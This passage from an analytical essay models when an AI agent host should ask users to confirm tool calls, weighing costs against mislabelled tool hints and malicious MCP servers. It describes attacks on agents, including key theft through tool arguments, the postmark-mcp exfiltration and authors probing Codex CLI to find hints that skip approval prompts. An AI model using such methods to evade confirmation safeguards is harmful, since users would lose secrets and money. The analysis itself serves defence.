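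Without the hint, 20% of the tools would be destructive, e would be 0.01 and the prompt would prevent ten cents of harm, so the host should ask. With the hint, the harm prevented falls below the 5-cent cost of asking, and skipping the prompt saves 4 cents a call if nobody is malicious. Brown and Cox make the related point that even accurate information has no value if it can't change a decision. Hints had this problem in 2025, when it wasn't clear that a host could let them change its decisions.

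How much of the 4 cents is left depends on the malicious term. If H is $10,000, roughly the cost of an emptied bank account, and a prompt would stop half of the attacks, the break-even q is 0.04 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1 in 125,000. If a prompt would stop only one attack in a hundred, the break-even q rises to 1 in 2,500.

The rule lets a host tolerate fifty times as many attacks when prompts are almost useless against them, because it only compares prompting with not prompting and doesn't judge whether the call is a good idea. If 1 call in 2,500 is an attack, each call costs the user $4 in expected theft. A prompt would cost 5 cents and save only 4 cents of that, so it isn't worth showing, but nobody should keep such a server installed. This is roughly what happened with postmark-mcp, where the attacker's address never appeared in the prompt.

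When a prompt stops half of the attacks, the host needs good reason to think attacks are very rare before skipping it. A theft that shows in the arguments, such as a private key passed along with numbers to be added, is one of these cases if the user reads the prompt. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and at that refusal rate the break-even attack rate would be about 1 in 34,000.

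If agents called the example's five malicious tools as often as other tools and every call did harm, q would be 1 in 981 and the tools would fail either test. For q to fall below 1 in 125,000, each malicious tool would have to receive less than a hundredth of an ordinary tool's calls. That's possible, given how obscure most servers are, but showing it would take evidence about who installs what, which a hint can't supply.

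The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Break-even q if prompts stop half of attacks | Break-even q if prompts stop 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0.001, H = $10,000) | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| No careless errors (e = 0) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Four times as many accidents (e = 0.004) | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five times as many accidents or more (e = 0.005) | Always ask | Always ask |
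| Attack costs $100 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 25 |
| Attack costs $1 million | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 250,000 |

Once careless errors are fairly rare, reducing them further barely changes the break-even. If every honest author labelled perfectly, it would move only from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 100,000, whereas cutting the possible loss from $10,000 to $100 moves it a hundredfold. Campaigns for better labelling are worthwhile while careless errors are common, but after that a host gains much more by limiting what a call can do.

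If e rises to 0.005, accidents alone justify a prompt and q no longer matters. Planted instructions could raise e that far, because they make a call to a mislabelled tool more likely to do damage. Self-interested authors could do the same. If rewards led honest companies to mark 27% of their destructive tools safe instead of 5%, then 10% of the tools labelled safe would be destructive and e would reach 0.005. For comparison, two copied policies alone made up 21% of the P3P labels in the 2010 study.

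Salerno and colleagues and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* both describe users who check less as prompts pile up. The rule leaves this out because it treats the value of a prompt as constant. Each needless prompt lowers r1 and r2 for later prompts, so c should include that loss as well as the six seconds. Including it strengthens the case for skipping prompts on harmless calls.

Some prompts, however, save users time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a decision model for when users should confirm an agent's steps in a long task. In an experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate points shortened the tasks by 13.54% compared with confirming at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Catching a mistake early leaves less work to redo. The experiment measured time and preference, so it applies to the part of the rule about accidents.

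None of these figures should go straight into a product, because the inputs are hard to estimate, and q is by far the hardest. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007), which models defence against both kinds of threat together, presents its results as qualitative insight for the same reason.

### Attackers respond to the rule

The most damaging objection is that q depends on what attackers expect to gain, and the host's own policy changes that.

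When a host starts skipping prompts for tools labelled safe, attackers respond most where prompts work best. Suppose an attack would bring in $1,000 if nobody refused it and costs $700 to mount. If prompts stop half of such attacks, the attacker can expect only $500 and stays away. Once the host skips the prompts, the expected takings rise to $1,000 and the attack is worth mounting. If prompts stop only one attack in a hundred, skipping them raises the expected takings from $990 to $1,000, so the attack is worth mounting either way.

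The rule needs a different q on each side to allow for this. Write q(ask) for the rate while the host prompts and q(skip) for the rate after it stops. Skipping then pays only when

c > r1·e·h + [q(skip) − (1 − r2)·q(ask)]·H

If the two attack rates are equal, this reduces to the earlier rule. Suppose the present rate is 1 in 200,000. The earlier rule puts the harm that a prompt prevents at 3.5 cents, below the 5-cent cost of asking, so the host skips the prompt. If skipping doubles the attack rate to 1 in 100,000, the corrected figure is 8.5 cents, and the host should have kept asking. Prompts also deter some attackers, and records of past attacks don't show this effect.

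Attackers can also find things out before they act, which can change the best defence. In an example by Brown and Cox, an attacker can strike one of two cities, with a 60% chance of success in city B and 30% in city A. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either. Because an attack on B is more likely to succeed, the usual calculation puts the whole defence there. But suppose the attacker can first learn whether an attack on B would succeed. Four times in ten he learns that it would fail, and attacks A instead. Defending only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending both cities lightly saves 576,000.

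A malicious tool author can easily do this sort of research. Codex CLI is open source, and anybody can install it and try different combinations of hints until a tool runs without an approval prompt.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe a method for estimating what an opponent will do. The analyst works through the opponent's decision, puts probabilities on whatever she doesn't know about the opponent's aims, means and beliefs, and gets a range of likely actions. Banks and colleagues call the probability of the opponent's choice the hardest quantity to obtain. They are also wary of assuming the worst, because it leads to expensive protection against opponents who are often not as ruthless or calculating as that assumes.

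Assuming the worst about a stranger's server costs a few cents per tool call, which seems affordable. To meet the objection, a host should use the highest q that could plausibly hold after it adopts the rule. This is close to what Brown and Cox recommend when a defender can't know the attacker's probabilities.

More defence doesn't always reduce attacks, either. In Zhuang and Bier's model, when a defender invests more, an attacker can give up because attacking is less profitable, or try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. A host that prompted for everything might deter less determined thieves but push others towards attacks like postmark-mcp, which no prompt reveals.

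Deliberate attacks are in one way easier to defend against than random ones, because attackers go where the value is and the defender knows roughly what to protect. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compares the two kinds of attack on ten cities. Its defensibility measure averaged 53% against deliberate attacks and under 9% against random ones, since random attacks mostly fall on places that nobody has defended. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a matching result for limited budgets in *Nature plays with dice*. A defender facing chance should concentrate resources where they have the most effect, while one facing an opponent should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

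A host should therefore ask the user to confirm calls where careless errors are likely and harmful, and hints help to find those calls. To guard against malicious authors, it should also ask before any call that could do very great damage, such as a payment or a shell command, whatever the hint.

### Losses with no upper limit

The break-even q is inversely proportional to H. If a single call could leak a company's entire customer database or empty its accounts, H has no obvious ceiling, and the rule forbids skipping at any rate of attack that anyone could demonstrate. After n calls without harm, a host can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in n. To show that q was below 1 in 12.5 million, it would need about 37.5 million calls without an attack, all made while attackers had the same incentives as they will have later.

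Some risk analysts would drop the probability of an attack altogether. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) suggests describing adversaries by possibility instead. Possibilities run from 0 to 1 like probabilities, but they don't have to add up to 1, so "nobody attacks" and "somebody attacks" can both be fully possible. A host can then treat theft by an unknown server as possible without claiming to know how often it happens, and focus on the size of the loss.

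The host can cap the damage from one call with a spending limit, a backup or a read-only login, so that the host chooses H. If the loss is capped at $100, even a prompt that stops half of all attacks is worth showing only if more than 1 call in 1,250 is an attack.

Caps work well for money and files but badly for secrets, because nobody can make a private key or an email secret again once a stranger has read it. The host therefore has to limit which secrets the tool can see.

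### One host, many authors

The rule also assumes that the host knows q for each server. If a host uses a single value for every server, it will be wrong about nearly all of them.

Suppose half of a user's calls go to the company's own servers, where 1 call in 10 million is malicious, and half go to servers that strangers wrote, where 1 call in 10,000 is malicious. With the other values as before, a prompt prevents about one cent of harm per call on the company's servers and 51 cents on the strangers', so the host should ask only about calls to the strangers' servers. If the host used the average of 26 cents, it would ask about every call and waste 4 cents on each call to the company's servers. If only a few of the user's calls went to strangers' servers, the average could fall below the 5 cents a prompt costs, and the host would stop asking about those calls even though they were no safer.

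A host can sort servers to some extent without reading their hints. Shi and colleagues recommend that hosts vet tools before the model sees them, using lists of approved tools and checks that each description matches the code. They also recommend downgrading or disabling a tool that departs from what its author declared. This catches a good deal of carelessness and some malice, but not a server that changes after the check.

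When a host can't place a server, it can honour only the hints that add caution, such as `destructiveHint: true`, because an attacker gains nothing by writing one. But then an honest stranger's correct labels save no prompts. In the tidying job from the first section, forty searches through a stranger's file server would cost the user $2 in prompts at 5 cents each. Asking once per session would cut that to 5 cents, and a user who refused would stop a malicious server completely. A user who agreed would have no second chance to refuse if the server behaved well at first and stole something on the thirtieth call.
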